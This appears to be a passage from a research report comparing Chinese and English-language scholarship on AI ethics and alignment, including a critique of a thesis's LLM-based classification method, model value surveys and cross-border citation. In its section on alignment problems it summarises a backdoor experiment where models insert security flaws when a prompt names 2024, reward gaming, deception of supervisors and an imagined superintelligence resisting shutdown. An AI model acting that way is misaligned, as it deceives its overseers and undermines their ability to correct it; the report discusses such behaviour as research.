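These authors are a small and prominent group, and they may not publish everything they think. As Logogram points out, Chinese experts rarely contradict Party guidelines in public, though they have more freedom where policy is unsettled. Official policy strongly favours developing AI, so a scholar who wanted a general slowdown might not say so in print. Another possible reason for their silence on a slowdown is that, according to the Fudan supplement, the 2023 letter had no clear effect and competition between models has since become fiercer.

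The dispute about continuity also affects the third claim. Liang's small steps work if each new system resembles the last closely enough for regulators to learn from their mistakes. If Yang is right about the breaks, the last small step could lead to a machine that nobody can correct. Yang's theory therefore supports stopping before that point more strongly than Yang or the Fudan report suggests.

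## Where Chinese and English-language concerns agree and differ

The most direct evidence comparing Chinese and foreign writing on AI ethics is a University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025). It compared 844 Chinese journal articles with 598 English ones by authors at EU institutions, all published between 2015 and 2024. Authors in both regions often wrote about autonomy and privacy. Chinese authors wrote more about security, uncontrollable AI and legislation, while EU authors wrote more about transparency, fairness, inclusivity and human oversight.

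These results are plausible, but the method is least reliable for recent Chinese articles. The thesis also covers AI ethics in general, with little on English-language alignment research.

### How Jiang compared 1,442 articles

Jiang searched CNKI for articles that combined AI with "morality" or "ethics" in CSSCI journals or their counterparts in the sciences, and found 2,339. A Web of Science search for English-language articles from the EU returned 879. To make the two sets more equal, Jiang kept all the Chinese science articles but only the most relevant 30 per cent of the larger groups of social science articles. Of the EU articles, Jiang kept those that were freely available or covered by the university's subscriptions.

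Jiang then listed 29 topics: 13 ethical issues, 11 remedies and 5 kinds of participant, such as companies or the public. Jiang gave each article and the list to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which marked whether the article discussed each topic. The "topic density" is the share of articles marked as discussing a topic. Jiang charts the densities but does not give the figures in the text or appendix, so the size of each difference is hard to judge.

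| | More in Chinese articles | Prominent in both | More in EU articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Security; uncontrollability | Autonomy and agency; privacy | Transparency; fairness; inclusivity |
| Remedies | Legislation | Ethical standards; trustworthy and responsible use | Human oversight; ethical product design |
| Participants | Scholars and experts; companies | Government; the general public | International organisations |

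Chinese authors wrote more about transparency, privacy, fairness and technical solutions after 2019 than before. EU authors wrote more about human rights and less about unemployment, uncontrollability and legislation. But only 23 of the EU articles date from before 2020, so the European trends are very uncertain. Among Chinese authors, scientists paid more attention to severe harms and called for international cooperation more often than social scientists did.

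Misinformation received little attention in either region. But four of the six risk-and-remedy papers on generative AI from 2024 discussed false information, which suggests that the literature on language models has different priorities from AI ethics as a whole. The thesis cannot show this difference because it does not separate the years after ChatGPT from the rest of the 2020 to 2024 period.

### How reliable are the classifications?

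Jiang checked the model against 78 hand-annotated articles. These came from eight groups, divided by region, discipline and period. Each group contributed ten articles, except one that had only eight.

The check uses a measure called the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's yeses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds:

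F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that two articles out of ten discuss environmental harm and the model labels all ten as discussing it. Recall is 1 because the model found both articles, but precision is 0.2 because only two of its ten labels are correct. The F1 score is 0.33 out of a possible 1, because a high score requires both high precision and high recall.

Jiang counted any score above 0.65 as good, and 72.8 per cent of the 232 combinations of topic and group passed. But the average score for Chinese social science from 2020 to 2024 was 0.38, the joint lowest. That group contains 568 articles, two thirds of the Chinese total, and most of the sample's Chinese writing on ChatGPT must be in it.

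The low averages are hard to reconcile with the pass rates. For 2020 to 2024, about 80 of 116 combinations passed. That many could not have passed if three of the four groups averaged 0.38, 0.38 and 0.40 over all 29 topics, even if the fourth group passed on every topic. The averages probably cover only the topics the model had trouble with, so its overall average may be higher than 0.38.

Many of the errors were false positives. The prompt asked only whether a paper discussed a topic, so a passing mention could count as much as a whole chapter. Jiang acknowledges this and excluded the three topics with the worst results from the analysis: environmental harm, public education and algorithmic literacy.

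Jiang also tried to correct the remaining errors by "calibration", which works as follows:

1. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.
2. Jiang multiplies each answer by the model's accuracy on that topic in that group, according to the hand-annotated articles.
3. A result of 0.5 or more becomes a yes, and anything lower becomes a no.

If the accuracy is 0.7, a yes becomes 0.7 and rounds back to a yes, even though the model was wrong three times in ten. If the accuracy is 0.4, every yes becomes 0.4 and rounds to a no, so the topic disappears from the whole group. A no stays at 0 whatever the accuracy, so calibration can never restore a topic that the model missed.

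With ten annotated articles per group, a single article can change the result for the whole group. Jiang's method would keep all the model's yeses in the group of 568 if the model classified five of the ten correctly, but none if it classified four correctly. A better method would adjust the total instead of each answer. If the model says yes to 60 articles out of 100, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9, the best estimate of the true number is 60 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 47, whereas Jiang's method would leave it at 60.

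Translation causes another problem. The model received the topics in Chinese for the Chinese articles and in English for the EU ones, without definitions. The English label "security" became anquanxing (安全性), which also covers safety, so Chinese articles could match it in more ways. "Legislation" became "laws and regulations", which an article could match by mentioning any existing rule. The Chinese label for "autonomy and agency" includes zhutixing, or human subjectivity. A Chinese essay on whether ChatGPT displaces humans as thinkers and a European article on a patient's right to refuse an AI diagnosis could therefore both count as raising the same concern.

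The two sets of articles also differ in discipline. Social science makes up 84 per cent of the Chinese articles but 45 per cent of the EU ones. Some of the difference over legislation may therefore be due to discipline rather than region.

Other studies support parts of the thesis. Zhu's hand count of earlier articles also found a preference for law, but ranked security only fifth among the issues. Two keyword comparisons found different contrasts between Chinese and foreign work. Lai Xianjin (2022), in *Trends and Prospects of Research on AI Governance*, found that Chinese articles concentrated on governing the state and society, and English ones on traditional management. *Research progress in AI ethics risk based on CiteSpace* reports that Chinese research stressed ethics in education and governance, while foreign research stressed medical ethics and mental health. The evidence for a greater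 Chinese emphasis on security therefore comes mainly from Jiang, and the translation problem could affect this finding more than any other.

### Culture, policy, funding and political sensitivity

Jiang attributes several of the differences to culture, drawing partly on Cai and Yin (2025). Their paper, *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence*, traces the Chinese approach to Confucian ethics and the Western approach to liberalism. On this account, Chinese scholars stress security because Confucianism puts social harmony above individual interests. They also trust a virtuous government, so they ask it to legislate. EU scholars want transparency and human oversight because their liberal tradition distrusts power.

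One problem with Jiang's account is that it uses Confucianism to explain too many things, including the stress on security, the growing interest in privacy and fairness, and Chinese scientists' attention to the public. An explanation that fits concern for both order and individual rights predicts neither. A tradition more than two thousand years old also cannot explain by itself why Chinese authors changed their priorities around 2020.

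Confucianism is also an odd explanation for a preference for legislation. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that people governed by laws and punishments will avoid trouble but have no sense of shame, and he recommends virtue and ritual instead. Confucian influence might just as well produce more articles on ethical education. Researchers could test the cultural explanation by comparing authors in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which share much of the Confucian heritage but have different political systems. Jiang did not measure whether the Chinese articles cited Confucian ideas.

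Policy is a simpler explanation for the difference over legislation. The EU has had a strict data protection regulation since 2018 and adopted its AI Act in 2024. China had no general AI law, so its scholars had more reason to ask for one. The Chinese government had also invited the discussion in its 2017 national AI plan, which, Zhu notes, called for research on legal, ethical and social issues and for a system of legislation.

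Policy may also explain part of the emphasis on security. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, the Communist Party sees AI as a core means of achieving its vision of governance. But the report finds that companies, scholars, local governments and the public all shape Chinese AI ethics, so scholars' opinions do not simply follow official priorities. Jiang also links the interest in technical solutions to China's strategy of competition, and the scientists' calls for cooperation to American limits on chip exports.

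Funding is one way policy could influence scholars. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (Zheng Huangjie, 2026), a paper on value alignment, opens with the government's "AI+" strategy and lists state-funded projects, including one on Xi Jinping's statements about the Civil Code. *An Analysis of Global AI Governance* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, three of whom work at the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder. The paper recommends further research on data security, transparent algorithms and a global framework for value alignment.

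Grants probably affect scholars' choice of subject more than their conclusions. Researchers could compare funded and unfunded articles from the same journal to see whether more of the funded ones discuss security. European authors also depend on public money, so funding may push both sides towards their governments' priorities.

Political sensitivity best explains what is missing from the Chinese literature. Jiang suggests that Chinese authors avoid the term "human rights" because Western governments use it to criticise China, and write about privacy and fairness instead. This is consistent with Zhu's finding that few authors used the word "freedom" or criticised the government's own systems. If authors also avoid asking who oversees the state, that would help explain why "human oversight" is less prominent, although the label covers the supervision of any AI system. Sensitivity explains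 less about why security is popular, unless authors find it safer to discuss harm under that heading.

Of the four explanations, the evidence best supports policy as the explanation for legislation and political sensitivity as the explanation for the missing vocabulary. Culture may still influence how authors justify their views, but the thesis offers no evidence that separates culture's effect from those of the other three.

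### Five problems in alignment research

Jiang's list does not include deception by AI, reward hacking or the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. The closest item is "uncontrollability". "Human oversight" means that people take part in designing and using a system. It does not address whether they could understand a much more capable one. The thesis also excludes authors who work only in the United States or Britain, and it excludes conference papers and preprints, where much alignment research appears. A comparison with that research therefore has to start from individual works.

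#### Deceptive behaviour

English-language researchers study deception largely by experiment. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

Jin and Liu share the worry, as do Sun and Wang, but they all drew on other people's experiments. Sun and Wang were most interested in what happens to a society that wrongly believes its machines are aligned. Their account complements the experiments because testing a model can reveal hidden behaviour but not how much people will trust the model if it passes.

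Xu Yingjin complains that ChatGPT makes things up. Inventing a book title, for example, involves no hidden aim, so it is a different problem from deception, in which a model misleads its supervisors and behaves differently when it can.

#### Gaming of rewards

A system games its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

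Yi and Xie's cleaning robot, which throws everything out, fails in the same way. Xia Yonghong's explanation that such failures come from a lack of common sense is too narrow. A capable model may correctly identify what people want and still exploit a faulty score, because its training rewarded the score. More common sense could even make it better at finding loopholes. Engineers therefore also try to improve the reward and detect cheating, which Xia's argument about embodied common sense does not cover.

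#### Oversight of stronger systems

People can correct a chatbot's arithmetic but may be unable to check a long proof or a large program written by a system that knows more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The stronger model outperformed the weaker model, but usually did worse than it would have if trained on correct answers.

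Yi and Xie proposed having one model evaluate another. Ge and colleagues recommend exploring ways of "governing AI with AI". Their proposal resembles the idea in English-language work of using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, but they present it as one direction for global governance, alongside transparency standards and data protection.

Chinese lawyers and philosophers pay more attention to who should have the final say. The March 2024 draft law would give people the right to a human decision, and Zeng Yi and colleagues also leave the final decision to humans. The two debates complement each other, because human supervisors need both a way to detect errors and the authority to act on them.

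#### Whose values count

The two literatures are closest on which values AI should follow. Yi and Xie called on scholars to build one universal moral framework for AI. Other researchers in China, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), argue that practical uses require models with differing values. Their paper, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, was published in English through a Beijing institute. They also ask whether a model can pursue a value, instead of treating the value as a fixed attribute. Their test uses social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own gains against those of others.

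*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), with authors in Shanghai, the United States and Abu Dhabi, also uses psychological theories to define values and measure how well models match people in particular contexts. The disagreement over whether to use one framework or many is therefore not between China and the English-speaking world.

Some Chinese authors, such as Chu, Xia and Wu, also want alignment to include ideology, which users might not support if surveyed. English-language researchers more often compare individuals, groups of users or national populations.

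#### The moral standing of AI

English-language writers increasingly debate whether people could wrong an AI system, and what they might owe it for its own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious or strongly agentic, and that companies should start assessing their own models for this.

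Most Chinese authors considered what a machine's status would mean for humans. Sun Xiaoxia considered legal personhood only as a way of assigning liability. Others feared that giving a machine the status of a subject would diminish human beings. Xia's principle of mutual recognition is closer to the English-language debate, as is Yang Qingfeng's image of a superintelligence that freezes in fear when people try to switch it off. Neither author explained how to find out whether a machine has interests. Legal personhood would not settle that question, since an animal can suffer without being a legal person.

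### Chinese-made models and American values

In 2025 several researchers also compared the values that Chinese and Western models express. The largest direct comparison with human respondents was *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly in Hong Kong. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered. One was a newer, 36-statement version of the moral questionnaire that Yi and Xie had used. The other was the World Values Survey, from which they took 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce or tax fraud can be justified.

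Each model answered each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, with no assigned nationality, as a Chinese person and as an American. Haslett and colleagues adjusted the answers to remove any general tendency towards high or low ratings. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each human respondent's.

All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the gap only slightly. On the World Values Survey, the effect of being made in China was about a tenth the size of the general tilt towards American answers.

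Much of the models' tilt toward American views came from a few subjects. American respondents and the models rated care especially highly, while Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. The models and the Americans also found homosexuality and casual sex more acceptable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less acceptable.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes because companies do not publish their training data. About half the text on the internet is in English, and Chinese developers may have trained some models on the output of American ones. Like Yi and Xie, they also point to training for harmlessness, which could raise the models' ratings for care.

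The study conflicts with an earlier paper by Hu Zhengrong and Yan Jiaqi, *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo and the Chinese model Ernie Bot 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 leading international news stories from 2012 to 2023. When given no instructions about values, the models differed clearly, and Ernie Bot came closer to the values China officially promotes.

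Both results could be right, because Hu and Yan asked about world events, where Chinese content rules apply most directly, while Haslett and colleagues asked mainly about personal morality. They also left out sections of the World Values Survey on security and political systems because some questions had no Chinese responses. A model could repeat China's official position on a war and still give answers about divorce that resemble American ones. Haslett and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that China may struggle to project its own norms through AI.

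In a smaller study, *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave a 40-item questionnaire to DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini. DeepSeek rated power and achievement much lower than the other two did, though the estimate of the difference is very imprecise. Segerer links the low ratings to collectivist culture. But DeepSeek often explained them on the grounds that an AI has no personal ambitions, so its answers may reflect how its developers want a chatbot to describe itself.

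The answers may not reflect stable values either. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) brought together tests of more than 20 models and found that both Chinese and Western models gave different answers to moral dilemmas when the wording changed. Models from both regions also favored the community in most dilemmas that set it against the individual, which fits poorly with a simple contrast between American individualism and Chinese collectivism.

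Even a perfect test of a model's values would not reliably show what Chinese scholars think. A model's answers depend on its training text, the people who rated its replies and the company's rules. That text may include little Chinese scholarship, since copyright keeps CNKI articles out of the data Chinese developers use, according to Cheng Ying. The human respondents in these surveys were not scholars either. Scholars may also object to models' answers, as Xu Yingjin did when DeepSeek advised an unmarried woman to put her own wishes before her parents'.

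## Who reads whom: citation, translation and joint work

Chinese authors who write about alignment cite a good deal of English-language research, but English-language researchers cite their work much less. Translations and summaries of Chinese work on AI ethics are available in English, but replies from alignment researchers are hard to find.

### What Chinese articles on alignment cite

The table counts the references in five Chinese articles: Jin and Liu's on psychology, Xia's on coexistence, Sun and Wang's on reverse alignment, and two from a mainland ethics journal. A work counts as alignment research if it first appeared in English and its main subject is getting AI to follow human intentions or moral judgements, or the danger that it won't. Textbooks and general papers on machine learning do not count.

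| Article | References | In English | On alignment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Liu (2025) | 55 | 54 | 16 | Papers on human feedback and Constitutional AI; Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power |
| Ethics article (2024) | 40 | 22 | 14 | Jan Leike and colleagues; Iason Gabriel; tests of moral judgement |
| Ethics article (2025) | 11 | 4 | 3 | Tests for ruthless or flattering behaviour |
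| Sun and Wang (2026) | 32 | 12 | 6 | An experiment in which further training on code made models misbehave |
| Xia (2025) | 27 | 18 | 5 | Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, in Chinese translation |

The fourth column includes two books that Xia read in Chinese and two that Sun and Wang read in Chinese. In total, 44 of the 165 references, just over a quarter, are to alignment research. Some cases are debatable. Counting general papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out a goal from someone's behaviour, would add five to Jin and Liu's figure.

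The authors' disciplines clearly affect what they cite. Jin and Liu, both psychologists, cite technical papers and even an introduction to AI safety by Richard Ngo published on the AI Alignment Forum website. Xia relies on books and philosophical articles and cites no technical alignment paper. A 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener appears in four of the five reference lists, making it the most widely shared source as well as the oldest. Wiener warned that people must be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

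None of the five cites research on what happens inside a model (interpretability), or the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues on hidden behaviour and by Burns and colleagues on weak supervisors. The authors know the problem of alignment and the main training methods much better than the ways researchers check whether the training worked.

Authors can cite work they have not read closely. Jin and Liu cite a paper on training models to follow instructions as their source for deceptive alignment, and in one place they support a claim about AI seeking power with a study of toxic chatbots. They credit a brain-inspired model of emotion to "Zhang and colleagues", but the only matching entry in their reference list is a study of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They list 16 alignment papers but never mention three of them in the text. Such mistakes occur in every field, but they suggest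 that the count overstates how much Jin and Liu used this research.

Some authors borrow the structure of an English-language argument but reach their own conclusion. Gan and Peng arrive at "natural justice" by the same three routes that Gabriel considered in 2020, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, but natural justice is not Gabriel's answer. In *Resilience Alignment*, Yu Guoming and Jin Liping (2025) start from two American camps, "effective accelerationism" and "superalignment", and treat them as complementary parts of developing and governing large models.

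### American essays in the Chinese media

English-language ideas also reach China outside the journals. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) studied 61 mainland media items about four essays that expect superintelligence within a few years. Duff is a British diplomat who did the study while on leave, as a fellow at GovAI. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were each covered in more than 20 items and probably drew over a million readers each. Threads about them on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 200,000 and 280,000 views.

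Duff classed 85 per cent of the items as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay, and described the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". The figure supports "serious" better than "engagement", because a writer who summarises an argument without taking a position has not answered it. High view counts show that people came across the ideas, but not that anyone changed their mind.

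Readers also received edited versions of the essays. All four essays deal with competition between the United States and China, but only 43 per cent of the items mentioned it. The financial news service Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Because the originals are freely available in China, Duff thinks that editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state. A post on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people discuss AI risk, had already suggested that self-censorship explained similar cuts to *AI 2027*.

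### Did anyone abroad answer Zhao Tingyang?

In April 2026 nfultz posted a passage about Zhao's argument that aligning AI with human nature would make it dangerous. According to the passage, English-language work on alignment and AI ethics did not cite, rebut or name Zhao between late 2022 and 2025.

Zhou reviewed Zhao's 2022 book in English and took it as a sign of what Chinese philosophy can contribute to the subject, so "no naming" is too broad a claim if it covers all English-language scholarship. But the review mainly explains the book, and it comes from philosophy rather than alignment research. The book also predates Zhao's 2025 talk on alignment.

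Ding had published an English translation of an essay by Zhao on superintelligence much earlier, in 2018, giving it a whole issue of the newsletter ChinAI. The essay also covers nearer problems, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and the way technology estranges people from one another. Ding was then a graduate student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the translation came from one of the centres of English-language work on superintelligence. Researchers could have responded to Zhao's early ideas, although Zhao did not yet attack alignment in this essay.

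An English-language volume of essays, written by philosophers in response to questions from the Berggruen Institute, also brought Chinese thought on AI to foreign readers. One contributor argues that AI will end humanity's special status and that people should make advanced AI as ethical as they see fit. This view is much closer to alignment than Zhao's, so foreign readers would at least learn that Chinese philosophers disagree. But the volume does not show that alignment researchers replied.

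One search of English-language preprints and two web searches found the translation and the review, but no alignment researcher who engaged with Zhao's argument. A citation index would be a better test, because these searches can miss footnotes. On this evidence, Zhao's argument has been named but probably not rebutted, so the claim is only partly right.

In the closest thing to a rebuttal, a forum user replied to nfultz that Zhao's low opinion of people came too close to justifying a totalitarian state. The user also dismissed alignment research as a prank that capital plays on consumers.

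Foreign scholars have answered Zhao at length on other subjects. In *Stepping out of Monotheistic Religion, but not yet out of Monotheism*, Xiao and Liu describe a three-year correspondence about culture between Zhao and the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon, which became a book. The two had known each other for fifteen years before the correspondence began.

Wang, another Chinese critic of alignment, did get an answer after Zilan Qian translated Wang's essay *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*. A reader published a response in English, calling some of Wang's frustrations legitimate but saying that Wang had no better solution. Wang's essay was easier to answer than Zhao's talk because it discusses particular companies and training methods.

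### Who carries ideas across

Newsletters and policy institutes do much of the translation into English. Besides ChinAI, they include ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and politics, and Logogram, which reports on Chinese scientists from Chinese sources. CSET translates official documents and statements by leading figures, such as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who heads Peking University's AI institute. Zhu objects to a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries cannot overcome, and wants China to think independently.

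Such projects give more attention to Chinese strategy and regulation, which matter to foreign governments, than to ethical theory. Song Bing wrote in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, that few if any of Chinese philosophers' discussions of AI had reached Western-language media. The institute has tried to change this through its research centre at Peking University. The centre and the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence jointly held a forum in Hangzhou and online, according to the institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*.

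Some authors publish the same work in both Chinese and English. Yi and Xie, of Microsoft Research Asia, did this with their paper on value alignment. The 2025 ethics article in the table cites the Chinese version, so the paper reached philosophers as well as engineers. The Fudan group also issued its 2026 report on superintelligence in both languages. The Chinese edition lists Angelo Cangelosi, a roboticist at the University of Manchester, as a scientific adviser.

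Others publish different work for Chinese and foreign readers. In 2025, Liu Chao published the article with Jin in a Chinese psychology journal and co-wrote an English paper on "co-alignment" with Zeng and colleagues. Every institution listed on the English paper is in China, so it is Chinese work for foreign readers rather than an international collaboration. ValueCompass, whose authors work in several countries, is closer to an international collaboration.

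Chinese philosophers can also publish in English-language journals based in China. One of these, *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*, published Cheng's *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution* (2024), which calls for an ethics based on a "relational self", sharing and "leisure labor". Alignment researchers are unlikely to look for work on their subject in that journal.

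Meetings bring the two sides together more directly. In June 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference that AI might plan as well as humans in about five years. He said that nobody could now stop research on AI's capabilities, but people could still reduce the risk from its intentions. Within months, Sun and Wang cited the talk to support their philosophical argument for treating AI as an equal partner in dialogue.

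Geoffrey Hinton spoke in Shanghai that July. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) writes that scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe "nodded gravely", but that this apparent consensus hid a "profound paradox". Dong adds that Hinton has given nearly all his speeches since leaving Google in 2023 under the same title. A famous speaker can spread a warning widely this way without learning much about the audience's ideas.

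Chinese scholars have also joined debates that began abroad. In February 2026 Zeng Yi discussed an international open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). In April the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with Zeng and Xue Lan, and Duff found a Chinese commentary about the panel on several websites. Zeng had already drafted the Beijing AI Principles and taken part in UNESCO's negotiations over "harmony". When the same few people appear at so many meetings, foreigners may mistake their views for those of Chinese scholars in general.

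### A sceptical view from 2023

In spring 2023 a Chinese contributor to LessWrong argued that foreigners were reading too much into Beijing's new AI guidelines. On Chinese AI safety forums, the contributor had found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, most of whom wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The post listed one significant organisation, Anyuan (安远), which was only trying to build up the field, and one technical alignment group, funded entirely by its founder. The contributor blamed this on a shortage of people who could move between Western safety circles and Chinese technical ones, and expected that there would still be no real field in another five years if nothing changed. One reader objected that the post gave almost no evidence.

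The forecast proved wrong well before the five years were up. Later in 2023, a team led from Peking University published a long English survey of alignment research, and both ethics articles in the table cite it. Jin and Liu belong to a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", as do Zeng and several co-authors. Jin and Liu's article lists funding from four public programmes. The contributor had found that colleagues thought AI risk was interesting and would consider working on it if a company paid well, so the growth in public funding may explain part of the change.

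The charge of repetition is more accurate, though only in part. The laboratory's name uses a term that OpenAI made famous, and all but one of Jin and Liu's references are in English. Even Xia's "value coexistence" has a precedent in an English article that Xia cites. But Xia's principle of mutual recognition and Sun and Wang's limits on an AI's lifespan are more than translated Western ideas. The post was also about activists and engineers, so it is weak evidence about the philosophers and lawyers who wrote most of the Chinese literature.

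### Why so few replies?

Language is the obvious obstacle, and even words that seem easy to translate can mislead. CSET's translators note that the usual Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence" (通用人工智能) generally means AI with broad abilities, not AI that resembles human cognition. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake an ordinary industrial plan for a race to build an artificial mind. In its English key points, Fudan University describes the danger of superintelligence as "a spherical risk of an existential nature". An alignment researcher would probably take this to mean extinction, but the Fudan group mainly means something else.

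Machine translation has lowered the language barrier. An AI system produced Qian's version of Wang's essay, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the English version of *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, the engineer's reply to Liu Yongmou. But someone still has to know that a text exists. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed on the essay. Japanese readers face a similar problem. Hou Naizhen (2022) surveyed Chinese AI ethics for them because little of it had reached Japan, even though many scholars there can at least recognise Chinese characters.

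The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* puts full articles online, including those by Xia and by Sun and Wang, but CNKI works mainly by subscription, which many alignment researchers outside universities probably lack. Cheng wrote in English, but readers must log in on the publisher's page to get the full text, and the login prompt is in Chinese.

Academic incentives and slow publication add to the delay. China's assessment reforms reward work in good Chinese journals, so authors have little reason to prepare a second version for foreign readers. Xia waited ten months for the coexistence paper to appear, and Sun and Wang waited nine months for theirs. Alignment researchers often post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so a Chinese article may respond to systems and methods that those researchers have already moved on from.

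Publication delays also make it harder to notice when two people have the same idea. Sun and Wang cite a 2023 Chinese article by the Hong Kong philosopher Su Chensheng on how the ethics of AI reshapes human ethics. They submitted their own account of reverse alignment in August 2025, and it appeared in May 2026. In April 2026, Su's *The message hidden within the pattern* described a "reverse alignment problem" in English. Sun and Wang do not cite that article, which probably came out too late for them to have read it in time.

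The two literatures also use different kinds of argument. Many alignment papers report an experiment that other researchers can repeat or dispute. Zhao's argument appeared as the transcript of a talk, and its large claim about human nature was not tested. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Bostrom and Carlsmith also argue without experiments, and alignment researchers often discuss them. Still, Zhao would be harder to ignore with a test, such as having the same model divide money in the dictator game before and after alignment training. Alignment researchers would have to explain a result in which training regularly made models greedier, and Zhao would have to explain one in which it made them more generous.
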